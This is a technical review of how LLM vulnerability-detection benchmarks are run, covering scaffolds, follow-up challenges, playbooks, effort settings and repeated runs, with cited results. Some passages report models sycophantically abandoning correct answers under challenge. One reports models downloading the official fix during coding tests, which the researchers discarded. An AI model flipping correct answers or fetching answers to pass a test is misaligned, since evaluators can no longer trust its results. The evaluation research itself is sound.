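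One review by Opus 4.6 and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by Opus 4.6. It isn't clear that using two different models caused the improvement, because GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer. On the 29 items for which every review succeeded, the mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76, a difference that was not significant. Song also couldn't check the records of the Opus reviews against the model's original output, and the program that matched findings to errors sometimes credited findings that had only the line number right.

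Agreement among reviewers is weak evidence if they all make the same mistake. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes a case in which more than 80 agents, including some assigned to challenge such claims, unanimously endorsed a supposed flaw in the cryptography library OpenSSL. A single practical test then showed that the flaw did not exist. Adding reviewers to a benchmark configuration may therefore make its findings look more certain without making them more accurate.

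### Reversals after a challenge

A follow-up such as "are you sure?" can lead a model to correct a mistake or to abandon a correct answer. A flip rate, the share of answers that change, doesn't distinguish between the two. For vulnerability detection, evaluators need to count changes separately for vulnerable and repaired code, because changing "safe" to "vulnerable" corrects a mistake if the code is vulnerable but adds a false alarm if it has been repaired.

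There is little controlled evidence on such challenges in vulnerability detection. In a pilot with 30 pairs and one model, Liu and Gao asked deepseek-chat to revisit its verdicts in light of concerns that had come up. It changed seven verdicts, and five of the changes turned a correct "safe" on a repaired function into a false alarm. It got 9 pairs right, compared with 10 using plain step-by-step reasoning. A pilot this small shows only that a second look can make results worse.

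In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) ran a much larger experiment outside code review, with eleven models. They replayed each conversation with and without a line challenging the model's answer. Both versions ended with the same request to answer again, so the difference between them measured the effect of the challenge. This control is necessary because models also change their answers without a challenge. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so up to 26% of the time on the longer arithmetic problems.

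Because the arithmetic problems had known answers, Huang and Zhang could tell corrections from new mistakes. After a mild challenge, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up wrong answers more often than right ones, by 65 percentage points. It usually redid the calculation, and most replies that showed new work ended with the right answer. Haiku 4.5 mostly changed its answer without showing any work. When the user stated the opposite answer with some confidence, Haiku gave up right answers more often than wrong ones, by 16.5 points.

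The wording of the challenge also affected which models looked most stable. How often a model yielded to an opposing opinion barely predicted how often it yielded to a bare challenge. Benchmarks with different follow-up sentences may therefore rank the same models differently.

### Carrying on after stopping

An agent may stop searching long before it runs out of turns. In *ABSENTIA*'s evaluation, an ordinary agent had up to 200 turns to search each application but used 59 on average. It declared itself finished in 24 of the 30 runs, and overall it found only three of the 30 known flaws. Telling the agent to continue could help, though these runs don't show how much more it would have found with more turns. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's results with and without a nudge for models that stop early.

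The success rates with and without the nudge are not enough to judge its effect. The nudged agent uses more of its budget, so a second, independent attempt of the same length might have done just as well. Telling the agent to keep looking also implies that something remains to be found, which could lead to false reports. Evaluators can test for this on code with no known flaws by counting the additional reports the nudge produces and checking whether people confirm any of them.

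### Whether the follow-up gives away the answer

The most serious objection to a follow-up is that it may reveal whether the model's first answer was right. Suppose a model guesses whether each of 100 functions is vulnerable and gets 50 right. The evaluators know the labels and ask "are you sure?" only after the 50 wrong answers. If the model changes its verdict 60% of the time when asked, it corrects 30 of them, and accuracy rises from 50% to 80%. If the evaluators ask after every answer, the model also changes 30 right answers to wrong ones, and accuracy stays at 50%. The model is no better at detecting vulnerabilities in either case, and the gain in the first comes from the evaluators using the labels to decide when to ask.

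The same can happen less obviously in a benchmark that contains only vulnerable code. If the scaffold asks for another look whenever the model reports nothing, recall will probably rise, but there is no safe code on which to measure false alarms. Readers should therefore check whether safe code received the same follow-up under the same conditions, and whether the evaluators fixed the follow-up's wording and the rule for sending it before they saw the answers. An operator who writes a helpful reply after reading a failed attempt can unintentionally reveal where the flaw is.

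ZeroPath's experiment largely passes these checks. It used the same instructions for vulnerable and repaired functions, and used the CVE and fix only to grade the findings. Farrag also used the same prompts for correct and buggy programs, and settled the design before the main run. *ABSENTIA* also ran the full version of its tool on the repaired applications, and the tool still reported the old flaw in two of the 19 cases it had detected. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) tests how agents respond to false accusations and hides the scoring rules from them. However, it challenges only correct work, so it can measure the damage a challenge does but not the mistakes a challenge might correct.

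A follow-up can also leak an answer through its wording. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) compared objections that named an alternative answer with objections that didn't, using multiple-choice, mathematics and medical questions. Models adopted the alternative 14.1 to 49.5 percentage points more often when the objection named it. When a model gives a yes-or-no verdict on code, "I think you are wrong" always identifies the alternative, because only one other answer exists. When the task is to list flaws, a follow-up that mentions a function or a CWE gives the kind of hint *BountyBench* tested. A score obtained with new information applies only to models given that information. Providing it isn't necessarily unfair, and SWE-Test openly tells models how far they are from a target.

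Telling a model about an earlier verdict has a similar effect. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, 2026), eight models judged code after being told that a previous analysis had found it safe or vulnerable. The earlier verdict shifted the models' own verdicts by 23.5% on average. Recall and false alarms rose or fell together, while precision hardly changed, so the earlier verdict affected how readily the models reported flaws more than how well they found them. If a second model reviewer sees the first one's verdict, its own verdict is therefore not independent.

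False claims that code is safe may mislead models more than false claims that it is flawed. In their main experiments, Liu and Gao gave models false notes about particular operations in PrimeVul functions. Telling models that a missing safety check was present lowered detection of real vulnerabilities by up to 19 points. Telling them that an existing check was missing never significantly lowered accuracy, apparently because the models looked for the check and found it. Having the model test each note in a separate call, then showing it which notes were false, recovered 12 points of accuracy for one model on 300 new pairs. The gain for a second model was about half as large and not significant.

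The same experiments show why evaluators should choose a follow-up instruction in advance. Liu and Gao tried several instructions meant to make models more sceptical of the notes. The best one told the model to treat reassurances as claims to verify. It appeared to give an 18-point gain on the functions used to compare the instructions, but the gain did not replicate on new functions.

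## Changing the scaffold, tools and reasoning effort

A language model can only write text. When an agent opens a file or runs a program, the scaffold reads the model's request, carries it out and adds the result to the model's next input. The same model may therefore receive different information in two scaffolds, and one scaffold may lose an answer that the other would pass to the grader.

### What happens in one attempt

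*ReAct Agent*, a documentation page from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a simple scaffold for evaluations. The scaffold first sends the model the task, general instructions and a list of tools. The model replies with a request, such as a command to search the code, and the scaffold runs the command and returns the output. This repeats until the model submits an answer or reaches a limit.

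A model that is on the right track, or has already found the flaw, can still fail at any step.

| Step | How the attempt can lose a correct answer |
|---|---|
| Passing on the task | The scaffold's instructions contradict the benchmark's |
| Running tool calls | The scaffold can't read the request, or the tool doesn't work |
| Returning the output | The scaffold trims away the line the model needed |
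| Managing the history | The scaffold deletes an earlier discovery or omits it from a summary |
| Stopping | The attempt ends before the model submits its answer |

Contradictory instructions lowered some models' accuracy in the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a large comparison of AI agents. The scaffold and the benchmark gave different instructions for declining a question, and some models then returned their explanation for declining as the answer.

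Unreadable tool calls can cause more failures than wrong answers do. *Evaluating LLM Agents on Automated Software Analysis Tasks* (2026) attributes 42 failures to replies that the scaffold couldn't read as tool calls, and 21 to incorrect results. Many of the unreadable replies came from DeepSeek-V3.2, which often returned nothing. The scaffold counted each one as a turn, so the agent used up its turns without doing anything.

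Scaffolds trim output because a program can print more text than the model can process. If a program prints thousands of lines before it crashes and the scaffold returns only the beginning, the model doesn't receive the output from the crash.

The history of an attempt can also outgrow the model's context window. The scaffold that UK AISI describes ends the attempt by default when this happens, but evaluators can have it drop or summarise older messages instead. Terminus 2, a scaffold that gives the model a single tool, a terminal, summarises automatically. It starts when fewer than 8,000 tokens of space remain, according to *Terminus-2*, the documentation from its developer, Harbor. One call to the model writes a summary, a second lists questions that the summary leaves open, and a third answers them from the full history. If the history has already overflowed and summarising fails, the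 agent may continue with only its instructions, the task and the current state of the terminal, and would have to rediscover whatever it had learned about the code.

Scaffolds differ in how they end an attempt. Some stop when the model stops calling tools, but models sometimes announce a tool call without making it, which ends the attempt early. UK AISI's scaffold waits for an explicit submission and reminds the model to continue. It can also grade each submission and let the model try again if it was wrong, which reveals part of the answer, as a selective follow-up does. When time limits interrupt attempts, small gains in efficiency can produce large differences in accuracy, according to *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026).

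Google researchers showed early on that a restrictive set-up could lead a benchmark to underestimate a model's ability. In CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark from Meta, the model received a source file and had to reply with an input for the program, without writing out any reasoning. Glazunov and Brand (2024) built a scaffold called Naptime that let models reason, browse the code, run scripts and watch the program in a debugger. GPT-4 Turbo's score on one group of tests rose from 0.05 in Meta's results to 1.00. Part of the increase came from allowing more attempts, but the score for a single attempt also rose, from 0.02 in Google's rerun to 0.71. GPT-3.5 Turbo hardly benefited, probably because it couldn't use the tools reliably. With 20 attempts, it scored 0.19 in the original set-up and 0.21 in Naptime.

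### SWE-Test's input-prediction tasks

SWE-Test compares scaffolds on a task much closer to searching real software. Its 60 fixed-target tasks come from 16 C and C++ programs, including OpenSSL, PHP and curl. To create them, Shi and colleagues ran a fuzzer on each program until an input reached a branch that no earlier input had. A branch is one possible outcome of a decision in the code. The repaired `read_score` has two, one that returns −1 and one that returns a score. A task in the style of SWE-Test might be to find an input that makes the program reach the line that returns −1. The fuzzer's input stays hidden and proves that the task is possible.

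| Reward | What the model's input achieved |
|---|---|
| 2 | It made the program take the target branch |
| 1 | It reached the function that contains the branch, but not the branch |
| Between 0 and 1 | It followed part of the recorded path to the function |
| 0 | It followed none of that path |

Only a reward of 2 counts as a pass, but the lower rewards help show where an attempt failed. Seven models made 420 attempts in Claude Code with feedback. Of these, 153 passed, 163 reached the right function but not the branch, and 104 never reached the function. Results also varied by program. The models passed every task based on the audio format Vorbis but only 6% of those based on an SQL parser.

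These tasks are a proxy for discovering vulnerabilities. Reaching the line that returns −1 takes much the same skill as triggering the flaw in the original `read_score`, since both require an input that makes the program request a position outside the list. But the model doesn't have to notice that anything is wrong, and the benchmark specifies which line to reach. The grading is exact, though, and there is no published answer to memorise. In the open searches described earlier, bug counts only loosely followed these scores, which is a reason not to treat a pass rate as a discovery rate.

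### The same model in different scaffolds

Five of the models ran in more than one scaffold. The table shows their pass rates with feedback, at each model's default reasoning effort.

| Model | Claude Code | Terminus 2 | Scaffold from the model's developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 41.7% | 10.0% | – |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 35.0% | 20.7% | – |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 35.0% | 3.7% | 16.7% (Kimi Code) |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 30.0% | 0.0% | 13.3% (Qwen Coder) |
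| GLM-5.1 | 23.3% | 1.7% | – |

Qwen3.7-Max also ran in Codex, OpenAI's scaffold, and passed 1.7% of the tasks, so its score ranged from 0% to 30% across four scaffolds. Every model did best in Claude Code, which comes from Anthropic, a competitor of all their developers. A model may therefore not show its full ability in its own developer's scaffold.

Each model attempted each task only once per scaffold, so luck affects the scores. The usual measure of this is the standard error, the typical distance between a measured score and the one that an endless supply of similar tasks would give. For a score of 40% on 60 tasks, it is

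√(0.4 × 0.6 / 60) = 0.063

or about six points. GLM-5.2's drop of 32 points in Terminus 2 is more than four times the standard error of the difference, so luck is a very unlikely explanation. But luck could explain why GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro changed places between the two scaffolds. They were seven points apart in one and eleven in the other, and neither gap is twice its standard error. SWE-Test shows convincingly that the scaffold changed these models' scores, but less convincingly that it changed their order.

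The pass rates also leave out attempts that received no score. Shi and colleagues report that Kimi-K2.6 produced one successful input in Terminus 2 and had a pass rate of 3.7%, which implies that only 27 of its 60 attempts were scored. Counting the other 33 as failures would lower the rate to 1.7%. This hardly affects the comparison with Claude Code, but excluding so many attempts could change which of two closely matched configurations scores higher.

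Kimi-K2.6 passed far fewer tasks in Terminus 2 than in Kimi Code, even though it made a median of 242.5 tool calls per attempt in Terminus 2, compared with 68 in Kimi Code, and asked for feedback 25.5 times instead of 4. Qwen3.7-Max, however, made fewer calls in Terminus 2 than in Qwen Coder. Lower activity alone therefore doesn't explain the low scores in Terminus 2, and the study doesn't establish what about Terminus 2 caused them.

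### Feedback as a tool

SWE-Test also measures the effect of giving the agent an oracle. In half of the runs, the agent could submit a trial input to the oracle and learn what reward it would get. For the seven models in Claude Code, this raised the average pass rate from 19.3% to 36.4%. The feedback helped agents reach the right function more often (75.2% of attempts, up from 62.6%) and satisfy the final condition more often once they had reached it (48.4% of those attempts, up from 30.8%).

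The gain from feedback varied widely between models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained 27 points, while Qwen3.8-Max, already at 50.0% without feedback, gained only five. With feedback, Kimi-K3 passed more tasks (21, up from 15) but reached the right function less often (31 times, down from 42).

The benefit also depended on the scaffold. In Terminus 2, feedback raised the five models' average only from 3.2% to 7.2%. Feedback doubled Qwen3.7-Max's score in Claude Code and Qwen Coder, but the model passed one fewer task with feedback in each of Codex and Terminus 2. An evaluator who tested only in Terminus 2 might have concluded that feedback helped little.

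### Reasoning effort

Shi and colleagues varied the reasoning effort of one model, GLM-5.1, in Claude Code.

| Effort setting | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 25.0% | 6.7% |
| Medium | 28.3% | 3.3% |
| High | 38.3% | 18.3% |

High effort gave the best result in both columns, but the evidence is weaker than the percentages suggest. With feedback, the rise from 25.0% to 38.3% is eight more passes out of 60, about 1.6 times the standard error of the difference. Without feedback, high effort had seven more passes than low effort, which is on the borderline of what chance would produce. The default setting, which the researchers used in the main comparison, scored 23.3% with feedback and 1.7% without, below all three named settings. A comparison of models at their default settings may therefore partly reflect which defaults the developers chose.

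More reasoning effort doesn't always raise scores. *Reveree* (2026), a study of reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code), found that an Opus model's score fell from 0.517 at low effort to 0.483 at high and 0.448 at extra-high. A Codex model's score rose from 0.241 to 0.345 at the highest setting, but fell at medium. These scores match whole numbers of successes out of 29. If the test had 29 challenges, Opus solved 15, 14 and 13 of them, and the decline could easily be chance.

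A higher average can also hide losses on individual tasks. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) reports that a model called Inkling solved 16 more questions at medium effort than at low. It gained 21 and lost five, failing all four attempts on each of those five. Some of the losses may be bad luck, because a model that solves a question a quarter of the time will fail four times in a row 32% of the time. Still, a model may miss particular flaws at its highest setting that it can find at a lower one.

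### The international joint test

A test by government institutes found much smaller effects than SWE-Test did. In the *International Joint Testing Exercise* (2026), run by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, institutes from the UK, the EU and Australia tested two open models, labelled E and F, on the 40 tasks of Cybench and the 79 of InterCode. Both benchmarks use capture-the-flag exercises, in which the agent must find a hidden piece of text. Each model attempted each task ten times. The institutes then changed one part of the set-up at a time, including the prompt, the tools and the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are.

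Neither changing the prompt nor removing a single tool had a significant effect on the success rate. High temperatures significantly lowered Model E's success rate. The choice of benchmark had the largest effect. With the standard prompt, Model E succeeded in 67.5% of attempts on InterCode and about 10% on Cybench.

Both models had lower average success rates on both benchmarks with each of the two alternative prompts, which asked for more explicit reasoning, but the differences were not statistically significant. On InterCode, Model E fell from 67.5% to 62.0% with one of them, and Model F from 56.5% to 50.8% with the other. The report acknowledges wide uncertainty intervals, so the data are compatible with no effect but also with a drop of several points. On Cybench, both models scored so low that a worse set-up could not have reduced their scores by much.

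Removing a tool also limited the agents less than one might expect. The standard scaffold had one tool for running commands in a shell, the text interface of an operating system, and another for running scripts in the programming language Python. When the researchers removed one, they left the underlying software installed, so agents without the Python tool ran Python from the shell, and agents without the shell tool ran shell commands from Python. The agents also used a text editor more, about twice as much for Model F and seven times as much for Model E when the shell tool was missing. The instructions still listed the missing tool, so the agents sometimes tried to call it.

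On InterCode, working around the removed Python tool increased token use 13-fold for Model E and 120-fold for Model F. The success rate alone would not show this increase. With a tighter token limit, some of these attempts might have failed. The institutes conclude that future tests should make more disruptive changes, such as uninstalling Python.

The run records show several ways a scaffold can lower scores. The scaffold cut short about 3% of shell outputs for both models, and 7.4% of Model E's Python outputs. In 33% of its attempts, Model F called a tool that didn't exist, compared with 2% for Model E. The scaffold also let agents give up, and Model F did so in about 40% of its failed runs under the standard prompt. On one InterCode task, the instructions misnamed a file, which caused four of the ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of faults in the test environment, such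 as missing files or failed connections, in 40% of Model F's failures and 13% of Model E's. The agents might have failed many of these tasks anyway, but such faults can lower scores in every condition and make real differences between conditions harder to see.

### Why the studies disagree

The most obvious explanation is that the two studies changed different things, so a large effect in one doesn't contradict a small effect in the other. SWE-Test replaced the whole scaffold, including the tools, the instructions, the handling of the history and the stopping rule. The joint test kept the scaffold and removed one of two tools with largely overlapping functions.

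The tasks also differ in length. Many InterCode exercises need only a few steps, and successful attempts in the joint test took a median of fewer than 20 messages. SWE-Test gave agents up to 24 hours for a task, and they often made dozens or hundreds of tool calls. A scaffold that handles the history badly could plausibly do more damage in a long attempt, but neither study tested this.

But replacing the whole scaffold doesn't always have a large effect. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in three scaffolds on programming tasks, mainly repairing real bugs. They also repeated runs with nothing changed to measure how much scores vary. On the 45 hardest repair tasks, switching scaffolds changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, the same as repeating a run. On a larger set of 445 tasks, they compared each pair of scaffolds on four models and could rule out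 a difference of more than five points in eight of the 12 comparisons.

The exceptions depended on the model. Qwen3.8-27B passed 70.1% of the larger set in the scaffold OpenCode, compared with 78.2% in Claude Code and 79.3% in mini-SWE-agent. Liu and Han link the lower score to replies that hit a length limit, which OpenCode does not continue. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode did best, passing 27 of the 45 hardest tasks in each of its two runs, while mini-SWE-agent passed 21 and 20.

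Having only a terminal can't fully explain SWE-Test's low scores in Terminus 2, because mini-SWE-agent also gives the model only a shell and scored about as well as Claude Code. The models may have trouble writing commands in the way Terminus 2 requires, or lose information when it summarises a long attempt. The scaffold may also have been poorly connected to the benchmark. Liu and Han cite an earlier study in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. When a model scores near zero in one scaffold but passes a third of the tasks in another, there is reason to check the set-up before drawing conclusions about the scaffold's design.

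Published comparisons often report large gaps without repeated runs. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a programming benchmark on which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code, a difference of 9.5 points. It argues that such differences are much larger than the gains of two to four points that papers present as progress. Its request that evaluators name the scaffold is reasonable whatever the size of the effect. But Liu and Han estimate that a test with 45 tasks would detect a difference of a dozen points only about half the time, so some of the published gaps may come largely from chance.

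A higher score that seems to come from a better scaffold can also come from access to the answer. In early runs with web access, Liu and Han found that DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the official repair in 71% of their attempts. They discarded those runs and blocked the network. If they hadn't, a scaffold with better web tools might have scored higher without making the model any better at programming.

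### Audit playbooks

An agent may also receive a playbook, a long written procedure for a security audit. A playbook is separate from the scaffold because it gives the model advice but no tools. *Transferable Self-Evolving Playbooks for Agentic Security Auditing* (Wang, Ng and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of playbooks while keeping the model and scaffold fixed.

The researchers had agents write the playbooks. Starting with an empty playbook, one agent audited projects with known vulnerabilities from 2023 to 2025, a second compared its findings with the answers, and a third revised the text. The researchers then froze each playbook and tested it on 371 vulnerabilities that became public between January and April 2026. They developed one playbook with GPT-5.4 and another with GLM-5.1, and also gave both to two smaller Qwen models, with a short supplement adapted to each. The table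 shows how many of the 371 vulnerabilities each configuration found.

| Model and scaffold | Empty playbook | GPT-5.4's playbook | GLM-5.1's playbook |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in Codex | 6 (1.6%) | 23 (6.2%) | – |
| GLM-5.1 in OpenCode | 36 (9.7%) | – | 42 (11.3%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B in OpenCode | 9 (2.4%) | 19 (5.1%) | 24 (6.5%) |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in OpenCode | 4 (1.1%) | 7 (1.9%) | 17 (4.6%) |

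The playbook made a clear difference for GPT-5.4. The study's headline figure, a sixfold increase, counts only findings that the agent proved with a complete demonstration. The increase is just under fourfold when every match is counted. GLM-5.1's gain of six vulnerabilities is small enough to be chance. The study also emphasises that GLM-5.1 with its playbook beat Codex Security, OpenAI's commercial product, by 42 to 34. But GLM-5.1 had already found 36 with an empty playbook, so that comparison is weak evidence of what the playbook added.

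A playbook can change which model looks better. With GLM-5.1's playbook, Qwen3.6-27B found four times as many targets as GPT-5.4 did with an empty playbook. It found about as many as GPT-5.4 did with GPT-5.4's own playbook. The gap between GPT-5.4 and GLM-5.1 is harder to interpret because the two models ran in different scaffolds.

The target count leaves out real flaws that weren't on the list, so it misses much of what the playbooks did. To account for these, reviewers checked samples of the unmatched findings that the grader, GPT-5.4, had accepted as serious. Among GPT-5.4's own findings, false alarms fell from 5 of 17 with the empty playbook to none of 25 with its own playbook. With only 25 findings checked, the true rate could still be above 10%, but the improvement is probably real.

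GLM-5.1's unmatched findings rose from 211 to 370, while the share that were false alarms stayed at about 45%. If the samples are representative, the playbook raised the real but unlisted flaws in its reports from about 117 to 204, and the false alarms from about 94 to 166. The official score included only the six additional targets.

Playbooks can also lead an agent away from a flaw. Wang, Ng and colleagues report that in roughly 2% to 7% of cases, the agent found the target with an empty playbook but missed it with the full one. They suspect that a fixed procedure directs attention away from simpler bugs that a less guided search would find. Random variation would also produce some of these losses, and the study can't separate the two causes. Because the researchers developed each playbook only once, the study also can't show how much the results depend on a playbook that happened to turn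 out well.

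## Repeating runs and setting the budget

A model can find a flaw on one run and miss it on the next, even if the code, prompt and scaffold stay the same. In Semgrep's whole-file test, GPT-5.4 found the FreeBSD bug in two of eight identical runs. Evaluators therefore have to decide how many times to run each task, how to combine the results, and how many tokens to allow in each attempt.

### Why identical runs differ

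A language model writes by calculating a probability for each possible next token and usually drawing one at random. An early difference between runs, such as which file an agent opens first, changes what the agent reads afterwards. *Agentic Security* (2026), a study of AI agents that test systems by attacking them, shows that if each decision has at most a 99% chance of coming out the same way twice, two runs of 100 decisions will match throughout at most 37% of the time, and two runs of 500 decisions less than 1% of the time. Two runs can still reach the same finding by different paths, so their reports usually agree more than their steps do.

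Lowering the temperature makes a model's output more predictable but doesn't remove all the variation. Even at temperature zero, where the model should always choose the most likely token, small rounding differences in the chips' arithmetic can change which token that is. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet classify add-on packages for AI agents at temperature zero, and 11 of 200 verdicts (5.5%) changed between runs.

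A model can report a similar number of findings in each run but flag different places in the code. Wu, Eykholt and colleagues (2026), in *The History Is the Detector*, scanned Pillow, a Python library for handling images, ten times with the small model gpt-5-mini. In each run, the model judged the same 8,115 suspicious places, which a conventional program had selected. Single runs flagged between 125 and 147 places, but the ten runs together flagged 243. Only 56 were flagged in every run, and 55 were flagged in just one. The model gave the same verdict all ten times on 93% of the 8,115 places, so the disagreement came from a fairly small group of borderline cases.

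Variation between runs can also reverse the result of an experiment. In the paired runs by Galea Curmi and Wilde, only 35% to 83% of the confirmed flaws that a model found in either run appeared in both. With the main change to the set-up that they tested, GPT-5.5 found 17 fewer confirmed flaws in the first run but five more in the second.

### The chance of success in several attempts

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, then

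pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

Evaluators don't know *p*. They run the task *n* times, count *c* successes, and calculate how often a random selection of *k* of those runs would include at least one success:

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. Suppose a model finds a flaw in 3 of 10 runs. There are 252 ways to choose five of the ten runs, and 21 of them contain only failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 92%.

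Putting the observed rate of 30% into the first formula would give 83%. This shortcut gives results that are too low on average, so evaluators prefer the second formula. With either formula, ten runs give only a rough estimate. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, and therefore with a true pass@5 from 29% to over 99%. An average over many flaws is much more reliable than the figure for a single flaw.

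Pass@k makes sense only if something can recognise the successful attempt, such as an oracle that runs the program. It is useless for yes-or-no verdicts, because guessing by coin flip has a 97% chance of labelling any function "vulnerable" at least once in five tries, even a repaired one. With written reports, each extra run can add false alarms as well as real flaws, and someone has to review them all. A high pass@k score may also just reflect erratic verdicts, as with ZeroPath's verification agent, which got 175 pairs right in at least one of three runs but only 49 in all three.

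### Why the average is not enough

Two models with the same average recall can benefit very differently from more runs. For example, more runs would help a model that finds each of a program's two flaws half the time, but not one that always finds the first flaw and never finds the second.

| | Average found in one run | Average found at least once in five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Each flaw found half the time | 1 of 2 | 1.94 of 2 |
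| One always found, one never found | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |

Suppose one model finds each of two flaws in half its runs, while another always finds the first flaw and never finds the second. Both models have a recall of 50%. Five runs of the first model will nearly always reveal both flaws, but extra runs of the other model will never reveal the second flaw. Evaluators therefore need to calculate pass@k for each flaw separately and then average the results. If they put the average rate of 50% into the formula, they would predict a pass@5 of 97% for both models, even though the second model's is 50%.

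Wu and colleagues' scan of Pillow is an example of this limit. They used an old version of the library in which developers had since found and fixed 21 vulnerabilities. The program that selected suspicious places passed only five of these to the model. A typical run reported one of the five, and the ten runs together reported four. Repeating the runs couldn't recover the other 16 because the model never saw them.

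Each additional run also added fewer new findings. The second run added 32 on average and the third added 18. Three runs produced 76% of the findings from all ten, and five produced 86%. A statistical extrapolation put the eventual total at about 302, so even ten runs had produced only four-fifths of the findings. The findings were unconfirmed, though, and those that appeared in only one of the ten runs may well include more false alarms than the rest.

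### Flaws that models find only sometimes

*Silent Failures in LLM Vulnerability Detection*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, studies flaws that a model finds on some runs and misses on others. Its researchers chose 50 public CVEs where detection was inconsistent and ran 50 models ten times on each, for 25,000 attempts in total. They worried that a run that reports nothing looks like evidence that the code is safe, when another run of the same model might find the flaw.

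To analyse the results, the researchers adapted item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates pupils' abilities and questions' difficulties from the answers. They treated the models as pupils and the CVEs as questions. They used three dimensions of ability, so a model could be strong on one group of flaws and weak on another.

The researchers used a beta-binomial model for the ten runs of one AI model on one CVE. An ordinary binomial model would treat those runs like ten tosses of a coin whose bias depends only on the estimated ability and difficulty, while a beta-binomial model lets the bias vary around the predicted value. The parameter κ (unrelated to Cohen's kappa) measures how closely the biases cluster, so a lower κ means more variation. The researchers estimated κ at about 6.8. With the usual definition of κ, the number of successes in ten runs would then have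 about twice the variance that the binomial model predicts.

If the predicted detection rate for a flaw is 50%, the binomial model gives a 3% chance of missing it in five straight runs. With κ at 6.8, the chance is about 8%, because the true rate for that model and flaw may be well below 50%.

The study also compared the cost of reaching an 80% chance of finding at least 45 of the 50 CVEs. The model that did best in a single pass would find 26.7 on average in that pass, and needed $41 of repeated scanning to reach the target. A portfolio of cheap models reached it for under $1. Models with different weaknesses are less likely to miss the same flaws, and low prices allow many more attempts on the same budget.

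The researchers' choice of CVEs limits how far this result applies. They left out flaws that models always find or never find, where reruns make no difference, so repetition has a larger effect on this benchmark than it would on an ordinary set of flaws. If the benchmark had included another 50 CVEs that no model could detect, neither option could have found 90% of the total at any price. The 90% target also doesn't account for false alarms. If the cheaper portfolio produced enough of them to take up an extra hour of a reviewer's time, that hour could cost more than the $40 saved.

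### Snyk's five identical scans

Snyk, which sells code-scanning software, measured how often models repeat their findings. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) ran five configurations of Claude five times on each of ten small JavaScript applications. All 44 findings in the answer key came from Snyk Code, the company's own scanner.

| Model and effort setting | Distinct findings outside the key | Of these, in only one run | Of these, in all five runs | Findings in the key that recurred in all five runs |
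|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, medium | 5 | 0% | 60% | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, high | 6 | 17% | 50% | 25 of 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, max | 36 | 47% | 17% | 26 of 35 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, medium | 60 | 62% | 8% | 29 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | 54 | 46% | 9% | 29 of 36 |

Across the five configurations, 134 of 158 matched findings (85%) appeared in all five runs, compared with 22 of 161 unmatched findings (14%). Half of the unmatched findings appeared only once.

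The scoring rules probably exaggerate this contrast. A finding matched the key if it named the right type of vulnerability, even in the wrong file or on the wrong line. An unmatched finding counted as a repeat only if its type, file and line all matched those of a finding from another run. If a model reported the same unlisted flaw on line 40 in one run and line 42 in the next, the two reports would count as separate findings that each appeared once. The applications were also small, so many of the listed flaws may have been easy to find every time.

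A finding that appears in every run can still be wrong. In one application, all 25 model runs reported that an attacker could insert commands into a database query, but the function printed the query without sending it to a database. In another application, all 25 runs reported a flaw of the same type that was not in the key, and Tal and colleagues think that one is probably real. Models can also miss the same flaws in every run. On the largest application, Opus 4.6 at high effort had an F1 of 40% against the key, and in all five runs it missed every listed flaw in how the program handled file paths.

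Snyk has an interest in showing that models are less reliable than conventional scanners, and it recommends in the study using both together. Snyk Code scores 100% only because its own findings are the answer key, as Tal and colleagues acknowledge. Snyk (2026) plans to add an independent key in a later version. The repetition counts are more useful than the F1 scores because they don't depend on whether the key is right, although the division into matched and unmatched findings does.

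### Echo's comparison of three models

In November 2026, the security company Echo published a comparison of Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, which it ran on two Java libraries and one JavaScript package using the same scaffold and validation process. Echo's press release, carried by IT Business Net as *Three Leading AI Models Hunted the Same Code for Vulnerabilities* (2026), reports 446 initial findings. Echo removed repeated reports, false positives, documented behaviour and problems that an attacker couldn't reach (Mitchell, 2026, *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*). Of the 121 distinct issues that remained, 100 came from only one model, 20 from two, and one from all three. People could easily mistake these results for a measurement of how much the models differ.

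Echo concludes that different models find different flaws. But *Three AI Models Scanned the Same Code. Their Bug Lists Barely Overlapped* (Smith, 2026) reports that each model ran only once per project, so the comparison can't separate differences between models from differences between runs. For the least consistent model in Galea Curmi and Wilde's study, 65% of the confirmed flaws appeared in only one of its two runs. Echo's figure of 83% is higher, so the choice of model probably has some effect, but three runs of a single model might also have produced lists with little in common.

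Smith describes a flaw that only Mythos found. GLM-5.3 never opened that part of the code, and GPT-5.6 Sol read it while looking for a different kind of attack. The two models might do this consistently, or a second run might have gone differently.

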